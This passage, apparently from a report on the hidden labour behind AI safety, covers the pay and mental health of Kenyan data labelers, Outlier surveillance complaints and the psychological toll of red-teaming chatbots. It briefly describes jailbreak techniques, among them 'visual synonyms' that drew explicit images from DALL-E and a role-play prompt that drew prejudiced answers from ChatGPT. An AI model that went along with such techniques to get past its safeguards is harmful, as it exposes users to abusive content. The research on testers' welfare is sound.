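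OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health. It said it understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit content, offered one-to-one counseling and let workers opt out of any task without penalty. Such an opt-out would have brought the work much closer to informed consent. In practice, labelers who gave up the explicit work could expect to earn less, because part of their pay depended on it.

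### Where the $12.50 went

Most of the labelers were junior "agents", who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, that $240 comes to $1.33 an hour, close to the minimum of $1.32 after tax that Perrigo reports for agents. Agents could also earn commission for speed and accuracy, and the senior labelers who checked their work earned more.

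| Labeler | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 OpenAI paid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, minimum | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Agent who exceeded every target | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| Senior labeler who met every target | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Lowest pay, according to Sama | $1.46 | 11.7% |
| Highest pay, according to Sama | $3.74 | 29.9% |

Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. It also said the $12.50 covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, so the rest was not all profit. Still, if OpenAI bought about 12,000 hours, the labelers took home only $16,000 to $24,000 between them, going by TIME's figures. Doubling their pay would have cost OpenAI roughly that much again, plus tax. When the story came out, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a $29 billion valuation.

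The $70 supplement was hazard pay and made up 29 percent of an agent's total pay of $240. It came to 5 cents per passage by Sama's count of passages, and between 1.4 and 2.3 cents by the labelers' counts.

In Quartz's *Open AI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT then sacked them* (2023), Sama defended its wages as almost double what other moderation firms in East Africa paid and more than double Kenya's minimum wage. It said it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, and that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour.

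Whether the claim about the minimum wage is true depends on which minimum Sama meant. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to $1.52 an hour at the time, according to Perrigo. Over 180 hours that is about $274, more than the $210 at the bottom of Sama's monthly range. For $210 to be more than double the minimum, the minimum would have to be below $105 a month. Sama's monthly figures are also hard to reconcile with its hourly ones, since $323 for 180 hours is $1.79 an hour. The hourly range may have included supervisors.

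### The image project and the early exit

In February 2022, Sama started a separate pilot for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or 56 cents each. The billing document that Perrigo saw listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse and others under codes for material such as rape and graphic death. Some of the images were illegal under US law.

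The companies blamed each other. Sama said that its agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI asked for it in "additional instructions" after work had begun. Sama's East African team objected, and the company ended the pilot and dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper checks. OpenAI first confirmed that the batch included images from the child abuse category. It later said that it had never wanted them, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it could not confirm what the files contained because it had not opened them.

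Sama then canceled the text contracts too, eight months early. In its statement, Sama linked the decision to the images, but the four labelers said managers gave them a different reason, that TIME had just published an exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. The dates support the labelers' account, since the exposé came out on February 14 and three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work". The image dispute fell in the same few weeks, so both may have contributed to the decision.

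Managers told the labelers that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again. One labeler recalled replying that for them the work "was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to other projects and lost the $70 supplement, and the rest lost their jobs. The workers had no say in the decision, which removed the hazard but made them poorer.

When Sama stopped moderating content for Facebook in 2023, it also stopped labeling text and concentrated on labeling images for computer vision. Quartz appears to have confused the Facebook moderators who lost their jobs with the much smaller OpenAI team in its headline.

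### Kenya in 2026

This kind of work continued in Kenya after Sama's exit. Michael Geoffrey Asia told Koebler that he had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for a data labeling company, then worked a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats with lonely people. He developed insomnia and PTSD and could no longer be intimate with his wife. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay and mental health services and against harsh non-disclosure agreements.

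The Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members in June 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). It is working with Kenyan ministries and a human rights organization to write a code of conduct for employers, as WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* describes. It also wants to offer free workshops for members whose work has harmed their mental health. The association has had some success with CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm that now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

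The association and WageIndicator, which collects data on pay, surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers in 2026. In the previous month, the women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main employer or platform, and the men 26,107 (about $200). An agent on the OpenAI project earned the equivalent of nearly 30,000 shillings with the supplement, so the typical respondent was earning less four years later, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is loose because the survey did not adjust monthly pay for hours and covered many kinds of data work. The survey was also small and voluntary, and it took place while more than 1,000 people, by WageIndicator's count, were losing their jobs because of Meta's withdrawal from another Sama contract.

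Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting. The causes included long hours and insecurity as well as the material they had to look at. Edwin Mwaura, who has labeled data for eight years, said that some people sit in a chair for 16 or 18 hours a day. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that pay stays low partly because employers have so many applicants that they can easily replace anyone who quits.

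### Data workers in the United States

American data workers earn far more per hour, but many are poor by American standards. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 workers with 15 interviews. The union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, announced the study in a September press release (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The two groups tested the questionnaire on union members and distributed it through social media and worker networks. As in the open survey of moderators, people with grievances were probably more likely to answer.

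The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 30 percent of respondents said they were paid for this time.

The report describes access to mental health benefits as limited or nonexistent. Only 23 percent of respondents had health insurance from their employer. About a fifth were independent contractors, who have no right to workers' compensation if the work makes them ill. But the respondents' jobs ranged from rating search results to moderation and red teaming, so these figures can't be taken to describe the conditions of people who handle abusive content all day. Many valued working from home, especially those with disabilities or caring responsibilities.

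At that $15 wage, moving the Sama work to the United States would have cost more in wages alone than the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid Sama, which also covered overheads.

### Graduates on Outlier

Better-educated freelancers in rich countries do a different kind of data work. Outlier, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, pays people by the task to write prompts, rank chatbots' answers and correct mistakes in subjects such as coding, physics and mathematics. John, the freelancer who told AlgorithmWatch about his falling pay, lives in Brighton, England, and was about to start a PhD in literature when he saw Outlier's advertisement.

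The main complaint about Outlier in Europe is surveillance. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) says that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, collects huge amounts of data about them and makes them submit to biometric checks to earn money. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) also reports noyb's claim that Scale AI never answered workers' requests to see their own data.

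The Dutch complaint describes a recording of one worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026, showing connections to trackers from LinkedIn, Google and other companies, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged a worker's cursor movements and typing. A third party could then hold a record of hateful or sexual requests that a worker wrote as part of the job, without that context.

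Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says it discloses its practices, contributors consent, and it needs the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Regulators will have to consider whether a worker who must agree to get paid has agreed freely. The same question applies to a labeler in Nairobi who accepts violent material because the alternative pays less.

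Scale AI told AFP that it offers Outlier's workers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline, and pays them at least the local minimum wage.

### Does exposure follow poverty?

Work that requires specialist judgment has spread to graduates in rich countries, while repetitive tagging and much of the disturbing material have stayed in countries such as Kenya. The graduates' work is largely additional. OpenAI's Kenyan labelers sorted abusive text, and there is no sign that specialist tasks such as physics questions were taken from them and given to Europeans. Most of the Kenyans in the 2026 survey also had degrees, so having a degree does not distinguish the two groups.

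The OpenAI contract fits the claim that poor people are more exposed to harmful material, since OpenAI sent its worst text to Sama, a firm that recruited poor people as part of its mission. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) cites a BBC estimate that about 75 percent of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, one of Africa's largest slums, though the estimate dates from 2018, three years before the OpenAI project. A study of 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found "constant exposure" to traumatic content without the required protection. Some of those workers had worked for OpenAI through outsourcing firms. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026) reports that few data workers in Asia and Africa can get help from anyone trained to treat trauma.

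But Americans do this work too, including moderators who earn over $90,000 a year, so the people exposed are not always poor. The work doesn't go to the poorest places either. Kenya became the hub even though Uganda is poorer, and WageIndicator credits Kenya's good internet access and widespread English. Kenya also has many young people looking for work. Fairwork (2025), a project that rates employers' labor practices, cites World Bank estimates of youth unemployment of 11.9 percent in Kenya and 4.5 percent in Uganda. Companies seem to look for people who read English well and have few better job offers, and many people in Nairobi fit that description.

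The evidence is much stronger on pay and protection than on exposure. A labeler in Nairobi plainly earns less than an American would for reading an abusive passage, and is less likely to get treatment afterward. It is harder to say whether she also reads more such passages, because none of these surveys counted them by country. The outsourcing firms could supply the numbers from their task records, but Perrigo found that OpenAI does not disclose which firms it uses, and non-disclosure agreements stop many workers from describing what they see.

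## Crowdworkers and staff who attack models for a living

Before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its early chatbots, and they made 38,961 attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in enough detail to show what it demanded of them.

For each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan, then had a typed conversation with the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the software showed two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful answer and gave Anthropic pairs of answers for training another model to score harmfulness, but it also doubled the number of answers the worker had to read. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

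Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and earned $20 an hour. Around the same time, OpenAI's labelers in Nairobi took home as little as $1.32 an hour.

The crowdworkers also had more say over what they read than the labelers did. Anthropic warned them about the content before they started, assigned no topics and told them to stay within what they could tolerate. It suggested taking breaks, going for a walk and switching now and then to less harmful tasks.

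About 50 people made 80 percent of the attacks, averaging some 620 conversations each. At roughly ten conversations an hour, that is around 60 hours per person. The remaining 270 or so people averaged fewer than 30 conversations, or about three hours.

### What the mood survey measured

Ganguli and colleagues report that the red team enjoyed the work and felt no significant negative emotions. But the averages they published come from a different task, in which freelancers from Upwork later read 1,000 of the conversations, judged whether each attack had succeeded and tagged its topic. Anthropic considered this potentially riskier than the attacks themselves, since the reviewers would be reading harmful conversations they hadn't written. It therefore let them preview each conversation and skip it, paid them by the hour, and set up a chat channel where they could talk to one another and to the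 researchers.

After roughly every 100 conversations, the reviewers could fill in a survey rating how strongly the tasks had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Anthropic received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73. "Upset" averaged 0.31, "ashamed" 0.24 and "hostile" 0.16. Some reviewers added comments such as "These tasks are so fun".

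The reviewers reported little distress, but not much delight either. No feeling averaged as high as 2, the middle of the scale. Averages can also hide one unhappy person. Shame averaged 0.24 over 49 responses, or about 12 points in total, which could be twelve responses of 1 or three of 4. The reviewers were also answering the people who paid them, although Anthropic removed the reviewers' names.

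### Guilt, sleep and intrusive thoughts

People who do this work as a job give darker accounts. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 moderators, labelers and red teamers in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and bring it back to the team. Two survey respondents kept going over past decisions and felt guilty outside working hours. Another could no longer watch certain films or listen to podcasts that involved crimes against children.

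Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. A red teamer's success can look like proof that they can think like an abuser. The researchers attribute moral injury partly to this adversarial role.

Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Brenda Leong, an AI governance lawyer, wrote about their own red teaming in the Boston Globe in January 2024. They expected to remember for far too long one image of a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's fist. They also described the worry that being good at this work reveals a sinister imagination. WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, interviewed them and reported that some red teamers were calling for more support.

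The survey averages in *AURA* are milder than these stories. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and the frequency of nightmares or intrusive thoughts at 2.56 out of 7, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red teaming, and only four of them did red teaming alone. The researchers later showed 14 workers a list of eleven challenges, and moral injury was among the three that drew the least agreement. This is weak evidence about red teamers because only one of the 14 listed AI testing as a role, and that person was a volunteer.

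### Why the accounts differ

The simplest explanation is exposure time. The red teamers in *AURA* spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content they tested, while most of Anthropic's attackers spent about three hours in total. Across the whole *AURA* survey, people with more weekly exposure slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link was stronger for hours worked without a break (0.43). Squaring 0.43 gives 0.18, so unbroken hours account for only about 18 percent of the variation in sleep quality.

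Subject matter is a likely explanation. Anthropic's workers could avoid topics that upset them, and among the attacks that reviewers tagged, few involved child abuse or self-harm. The models produced only text, whereas Selinger and Leong's worst memory is of a picture. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common topics, but about four in five of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey were white, so many of them probably did not have to read racist abuse aimed at their own group.

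Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. A Mechanical Turk worker who hated the first conversation could leave and never come back, but someone hurt by the work has more reason to join a study of workers' well-being or write to a newspaper.

The researchers also asked different questions. Anthropic asked reviewers how they felt about tasks they had just finished. Its list of ten emotions included shame, but it did not ask about guilt, poor sleep or intrusive thoughts, which may come later. Zhang and colleagues asked about sleep and intrusive thoughts, but only once, so they could not tell how people had been before taking the job. A later experiment in Korea measured red teamers before and after the work.

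Both sets of findings can be right. Writing attacks for a few hours on topics they choose probably leaves most adults unharmed, while months of assigned work seem to hurt some people badly. The 50 crowdworkers who wrote most of Anthropic's attacks fall between these groups, but Ganguli and colleagues do not report separately how these workers felt.

### Playing the attacker

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries its own risk because testers help create the harmful exchange, work they call interactional labor. The tester plays a malicious user, works out what harm that user could do, records what the model produced and how, and then starts again. Unlike a moderator, who can blame a racist message on whoever wrote it, a red teamer who spends an hour coaxing the same message out of a model has written half of the conversation.

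Part of their evidence comes from studies of American veterans. Several found that veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD than those who had not, even after the researchers accounted for exposure to violence. This comparison separates the effect of doing harm from the effect of seeing it. Another example is slaughterhouse workers, who also have high rates of depression and anxiety. But these soldiers and workers killed people or animals, while a red teamer knows that the other party is software and usually believes that the attack will protect someone. The studies support the idea that taking part adds to the harm of watching, but they can't show how much it adds when nobody gets hurt.

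Actors are closer to red teamers in this respect, because their cruelty and suffering are pretend. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to notice the symptoms in their own lives. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. These cases show that a role can affect performers outside work, but not how often it does. An actor may also spend months playing one character with voice and body, whereas a red teamer may type as a harasser for twenty minutes and as a fraudster later that day.

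The closest evidence is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Milgram told volunteers to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, though the shocks were fake. Slater and colleagues replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. Participants knew she was not real, yet they showed physical signs of stress when they shocked her. Those who communicated with her only by text also reacted, but less strongly.

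So people can feel stress even when they know the victim is artificial. But most chatbot testing resembles the text version of the experiment, which had the weaker effect. The virtual woman was also a victim, while a chatbot asked for bomb-making instructions is more like an accomplice. And a stress reaction during an experiment is weak evidence of guilt or poor sleep a month later. On the other hand, a professional tester may repeat the attack every working day, while participants gave the shocks only during an experiment. The evidence makes lasting harm plausible but does not show how many red teamers will suffer it.

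Some of the supporting figures should be treated with caution. Pendse and colleagues write that 93.1 percent of the moderators in the open survey by Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe distress, but the survey found 34.6 percent. The papers that warn about red teaming are also not fully independent of one another, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote *AURA*, the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, and *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which relies heavily on the other two.

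### Safeguards from other professions

Since red teaming has few safeguards of its own, Pendse and colleagues look for them in four older jobs.

Actors use two routines to leave a character behind. In de-roling, performers reinforce who they are outside the part, for example by imagining the character as a separate person. In debriefing, the cast talk about how playing their parts felt. Since many red teamers work from home, Pendse and colleagues suggest using separate computer profiles or chat programs for attacks, so that closing one marks the end of the role. They would also like red teamers to have an organization, similar to the American actors' union, that could bargain for debriefing time and arrange health insurance for people who move between short contracts.

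Therapists face what the paper calls compassion fatigue, a loss of feeling for others from dealing with one case of suffering after another. One remedy from social work is to vary each person's caseload. Another is to see the individual case as part of a larger cause, which for a red teamer would be making AI safe to use.

War photographers treat disturbing images as a hazard that depends on the dose, like radiation. They write down how stress usually shows in their behavior, emotions, beliefs and bodies, and cut their exposure when those signs appear. Some imagine putting on a raincoat before they look at the pictures. Newsrooms have also appointed staff who know the culture and can spot a colleague in trouble.

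Red teamers can borrow techniques from moderators, such as making an image smaller or turning off the sound. Many moderators distrusted counselors their employer had chosen, so Pendse and colleagues recommend support independent of the company, journaling exercises for people who don't want to talk, and paid peer advocates who have done the work themselves.

The hierarchy of controls shows how much of this leaves the exposure in place.

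| Level | Safeguard | Borrowed from | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | None | | |
| Substitute | None | | |
| Engineer | Smaller images, no sound | Moderators | During exposure |
| Organize | A varied mix of projects | Therapists | Before exposure |
| Organize | Fixed time for de-roling and debriefing | Actors | After exposure |
| Organize | A colleague who looks out for distress | War photographers | Mostly after exposure |
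| Protect the individual | An imaginary raincoat | War photographers | Before exposure |
| Protect the individual | A list of personal warning signs | War photographers | Once stress begins |
| Protect the individual | Independent counseling, journaling and peer support | Moderators | After exposure |
| Protect the individual | A sense of the larger cause | Therapists | Mostly after exposure |

Only shrinking images and muting sound change what the tester sees and hears, and neither works for text. Most of the other measures help people recover from something they have already read. Pendse and colleagues did not test any of these measures on red teamers.

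*AURA* contains a higher-ranked example, in which some red teamers sent the model prompts from a prepared list. One found it reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". The list removes the need to invent cruel prompts, the part of the job that Pendse and colleagues consider special to red teaming, but someone still has to read the answers. A list of known attacks will also miss the new ones that companies hire people to find.

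Confidentiality could undermine the debriefings. Pendse and colleagues hope non-disclosure agreements do not cover feelings, so testers from different companies could compare how the work affected them. A tester could probably say "I feel terrible" without breaking such an agreement, but explaining why would often mean describing what an unreleased model had produced.

### Who gets the worst material

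*Organization Matters*, a 2025 study of red teaming in China, drew on interviews with 17 people who did the work or were close to it. It found that the job often fell to students, recent graduates and women. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a "blue team" of 17 senior engineers defending the system. In another case, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns.

A woman who worked for an e-commerce company said that most of the people testing for AI-generated pornography were men when she joined. Her predecessor, a man, told her that the images had affected his sex life, and her manager also thought the work was bad for men's health. Men who objected moved to other tasks or left. Managers saw women as more stable and less likely to quit, and in time women did all of this testing.

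This is one person's description of one company, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so it can't show how common the practice is. But it is an example of how a company can respond to evidence of harm by changing who suffers it. The managers accepted that the images could hurt people, then assigned the images to the workers they thought least likely to leave. The Belmont Report's principle of justice forbids something close to this in research.

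Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health, and another felt guilty about adding to the suffering of colleagues. By contrast, all 67 workers in *AURA* reported access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers used it. One interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning people who worked for outside contractors.

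Companies can also take away the satisfaction that makes the work bearable. Pendse and colleagues recommend telling red teamers which safety features came out of their attacks, but that works only if the company wants to know about the faults. In *Organization Matters*, a tester whose team had found a serious hole in a weather forecasting system recalled that leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another said his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win. Testers in that position do the unpleasant work and then watch the company ignore the result, and failing to prevent harm is a recognized cause of moral injury.

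### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalized groups. It calls mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial", but does not say which mental health resources OpenAI provides, who can use them or for how long after a project ends.

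OpenAI has been more specific about pay and confidentiality. In 2023 it invited experts in fields from chemistry to child safety to join a Red Teaming Network. It promised to pay them for time spent on projects and required non-disclosure agreements, which could keep the work confidential indefinitely. Members could contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, less than the typical red teamer in *AURA* worked in a week. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms for third-party assessors, whom the company distinguishes from red teamers. OpenAI offers to pay these assessors regardless of what they find and reviews what they want to publish, but the document does not mention their mental health.

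An outside expert who has another career and tests models for ten hours a year can turn down the next project, and may need little more protection than a clear warning. The interns in China had neither another career nor such limited hours. OpenAI's published terms suit the expert much better than someone who depends on the work.

The testing does prevent harm. Before OpenAI released one of its DALL-E image generators, red teamers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. The company strengthened its defenses before the release. If the testers had not seen those pictures, users would probably have discovered the trick, and some would have used it on purpose.

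### Does automation remove the exposure?

In automated red teaming, one model writes the attacks and often another grades the answers, so ideally nobody has to write or read the harmful exchange. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3. Human testers first found gaps in the safeguards against misinformation, sexual images and self-harm. GPT-4 then wrote many more prompts modeled on theirs, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused the forbidden requests or rewrote them safely.

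Some people had to do the unpleasant work first, but their prompts could then be reused in later tests. Anthropic's release of its 38,961 attacks has a similar benefit, since other developers can train filters on them without asking new crowdworkers to write abusive prompts. The benefit is temporary because models change, and Ahmad and colleagues caution that the findings of one red-teaming exercise may not apply to the next version.

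Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* had not gone nearly this far. Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One pointed out that people must label harmful material to train the tools meant to protect them from it, and called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Another said human experts would have to supply the first examples whenever a tool was applied to a new field.

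As in data labeling, even a good tool may leave people with the worst cases. Pendse and colleagues expect automation to handle familiar attacks and leave human testers with whatever is rare in the training data, which could be more disturbing than what they see now. Suppose a team reads 1,000 conversations a week, 50 of them severe. It then installs software that handles 900 and passes on the 100 it can't classify reliably, including 45 of the severe ones. The team now reads 90 percent fewer conversations, but only 10 percent fewer severe ones.

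Automated attacks are also cheap, so the company might run 10,000 conversations instead of 1,000. If the proportions stay the same, the software sends the team 1,000 conversations, of which 450 are severe. The team then reads as many conversations as it did before automation, but nine times as many severe ones. Whether automation protects people therefore depends on how the employer uses the time it saves. A productivity target would encourage this increase in severe material, but a cap on how many severe items each person reads would prevent it.

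The checking is hard to avoid because people disagree about what counts as harm. Three reviewers read each of Anthropic's 1,000 attack transcripts, for 3,000 readings in total, and their agreement on a yes-or-no verdict was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A company that wants a reliable standard for its automated grader may need several people to read each difficult conversation.

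Moving people from attacking models to reviewing machine-written attacks would also change the kind of risk they face. Reviewers have less reason to feel guilty about attacks they did not devise, but they lose the crowdworker's freedom to choose the subject. Anthropic thought reviewing was potentially the riskier task, while Pendse and colleagues worry more about the attacker's role. Neither they nor Ganguli and colleagues compared the two jobs directly.

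There is also little evidence on whether red teamers are better off seeing a small amount of extreme material or a large amount of milder abuse. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* notes that in 2026 there was little research on how the risk to red teamers varies with the severity of the content. Employers who automate the milder work leave the remaining red teamers with a smaller amount of more extreme material, without knowing how this affects them.

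## A Korean experiment with red teamers from a stereotyped group

People who have faced a prejudice often recognize it where others miss it, so they are useful testers of a chatbot that might repeat it. But to test the chatbot, they have to get it to insult them. Pendse and colleagues argue that good red teaming depends on testers' identities and experiences. The people best qualified for a test may therefore also be the ones it can hurt most.

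*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, by Sieun Kim and colleagues at two South Korean universities, describes an experiment in which 20 people from a stereotyped group did red teaming. The researchers measured participants' mood and self-regard before and after the task, which neither Anthropic's mood survey nor *AURA* did.

### The case for recruiting insiders

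How much a tester from the targeted group adds depends on whether the job is to judge a chatbot's answers or to provoke them. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested both at Google DeepMind in *STAR*, paying 313 people in the United States to attack a chatbot or rate other people's conversations with it. Some attackers had to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest.

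Members of the targeted group who rated the conversations judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases. The paper's text gives 30 percent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39, so the gap may be only six or seven points. Most of the gap came from hate speech. The difference on stereotypes was three points, which could be chance. Insiders also objected more often than outsiders to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes.

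Insiders had no measurable advantage as attackers. They got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for outsiders, who also know the common insults.

Other research suggests that insiders' judgment is valuable but not uniform. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that people in some groups, but not all, had a mild tendency to rate hate against their own group as more severe. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides disagreement within a community. A company that hires three people to represent a group may get only their individual opinions, and hiring more exposes more people to the insults.

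Weidinger and colleagues also argue, on grounds other than accuracy, that the people a slur targets have more right than others to say whether it is offensive. A test without them leaves that decision to outsiders, and denying them paid work in order to protect them would be another way of excluding them.

On the other hand, recruiting people by identity can lead to assigning them tasks by identity, as when a company in *Organization Matters* steered women into testing for pornography. If insiders are better judges but no better at attacking, a company could leave the attacks to outsiders and ask insiders only to rate the answers, which would spare them from having to elicit the insults they read.

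### Forty-five minutes against a chatbot

Kim and colleagues studied prejudice against graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which are derogatorily called *jibangdae*. Employers may rate these graduates below those of elite universities for identical performance, and the stigma extends to dating and marriage. Many people in South Korea find the prejudice easy to justify because admission to a top university looks like a reward for effort, although family income and home region also affect who gets in.

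The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the study might involve offensive content about educational background. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they selected 20, aged 19 to 38. Before the selection, applicants completed a questionnaire on trauma symptoms, and the researchers excluded seven who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counseling.

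Each participant joined a single video call. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 45 minutes trying to get prejudiced answers from a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. They could adapt prompt templates or write their own. One participant, a private tutor, asked ChatGPT to imagine a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then phones a friend about him. In the reply, the parent called the tutor shabby and said he lacked confidence.

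The participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. Attacks averaged 6.7 exchanges each, so a typical participant went through about 27 exchanges in the 45 minutes.

A university ethics board approved the plan, a step that company testing often skips. On the day, the researchers explained the risks again and asked participants to confirm their consent. Anyone could pause or stop and still get full pay, and one person stopped ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counseling psychology watched for distress. After the task, participants had a break of at least five minutes with a guided breathing exercise, then an interview and a debriefing, in which the researchers explained the purpose of the study and said that discomfort was a natural reaction. Participants also received contact details for free counseling in the following week.

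Each participant received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or $15.20 to $19 an hour. Anthropic's American crowdworkers earned about the same. Kim and colleagues argue that pay for such work should recognize emotional labor and lived experience, but they do not say whether the $38 included anything extra for either.

### Distress rose and group regard fell

Participants completed the same questionnaires just before and just after the task. Kim and colleagues report most of the changes as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes (a measure of how much people's reactions varied). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

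| Measure | What it covers | After the task | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Distress at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative mood | Strength of unpleasant emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness | Expecting others to judge them by their university | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Regard for their group and their place in it | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | Sense of their own worth | No measurable change | 0.27 |
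| Positive mood | Strength of pleasant emotions | No measurable change | 0.08 |

The last two values are the paper's test statistics divided by the square root of 20, the number of participants. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 would mean that about 17 of the 20 people felt worse afterward, but *d* does not measure how much worse. If everyone's distress had risen by 3 to 7 points out of 100, *d* would be very large even though nobody had become much more upset.

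The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain of the four changes. Its p-value was 0.049, so if the task had no effect, a change at least that large would occur about one time in 20. With six independent measures, the chance of at least one such false positive is about 26 percent. The increases in distress, negative mood and stigma consciousness are strong enough that testing six measures does not cast serious doubt on them.

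Two parts of participants' collective self-esteem fell. They became less confident that other people respected their group, and felt less worthy as members of it. Their own opinion of the group did not measurably change.

Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have protected their individual self-esteem even as their regard for the group fell. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and a study of only 20 people would usually not detect a drop of that size. The average may also hide differences between participants, since those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (a correlation of −0.58).

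### Hurt and pride in the same session

The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants who reacted badly. One noticed her heart pounding and found herself accepting the insults instead of contesting them. Others felt hurt and tense, feared their future might not turn out well, or felt drained and ashamed. One of the five had rated his discomfort with the stereotype at the lowest point on a four-point scale, and the trauma screen had not flagged him either.

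A job seeker who had given the same lowest rating explained why insults from a chatbot could be worse than insults from a person: "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". She knew the model had learned from a vast amount of text, so she took its answer to be what people secretly think. Several others reasoned the same way. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a chatbot told to play a snob will give snobbish answers whatever most people believe. Kim and colleagues recommend teaching participants more about how models produce harmful answers before the red teaming starts.

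Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Participants described a new sense of control over a technology they had previously used only for help. Some saw themselves as protecting others from the same prejudice. One said that "these wounds have to accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust". Another participant, one of the five with worrying reactions, said that the answers had hurt her but that she was proud her attack had succeeded.

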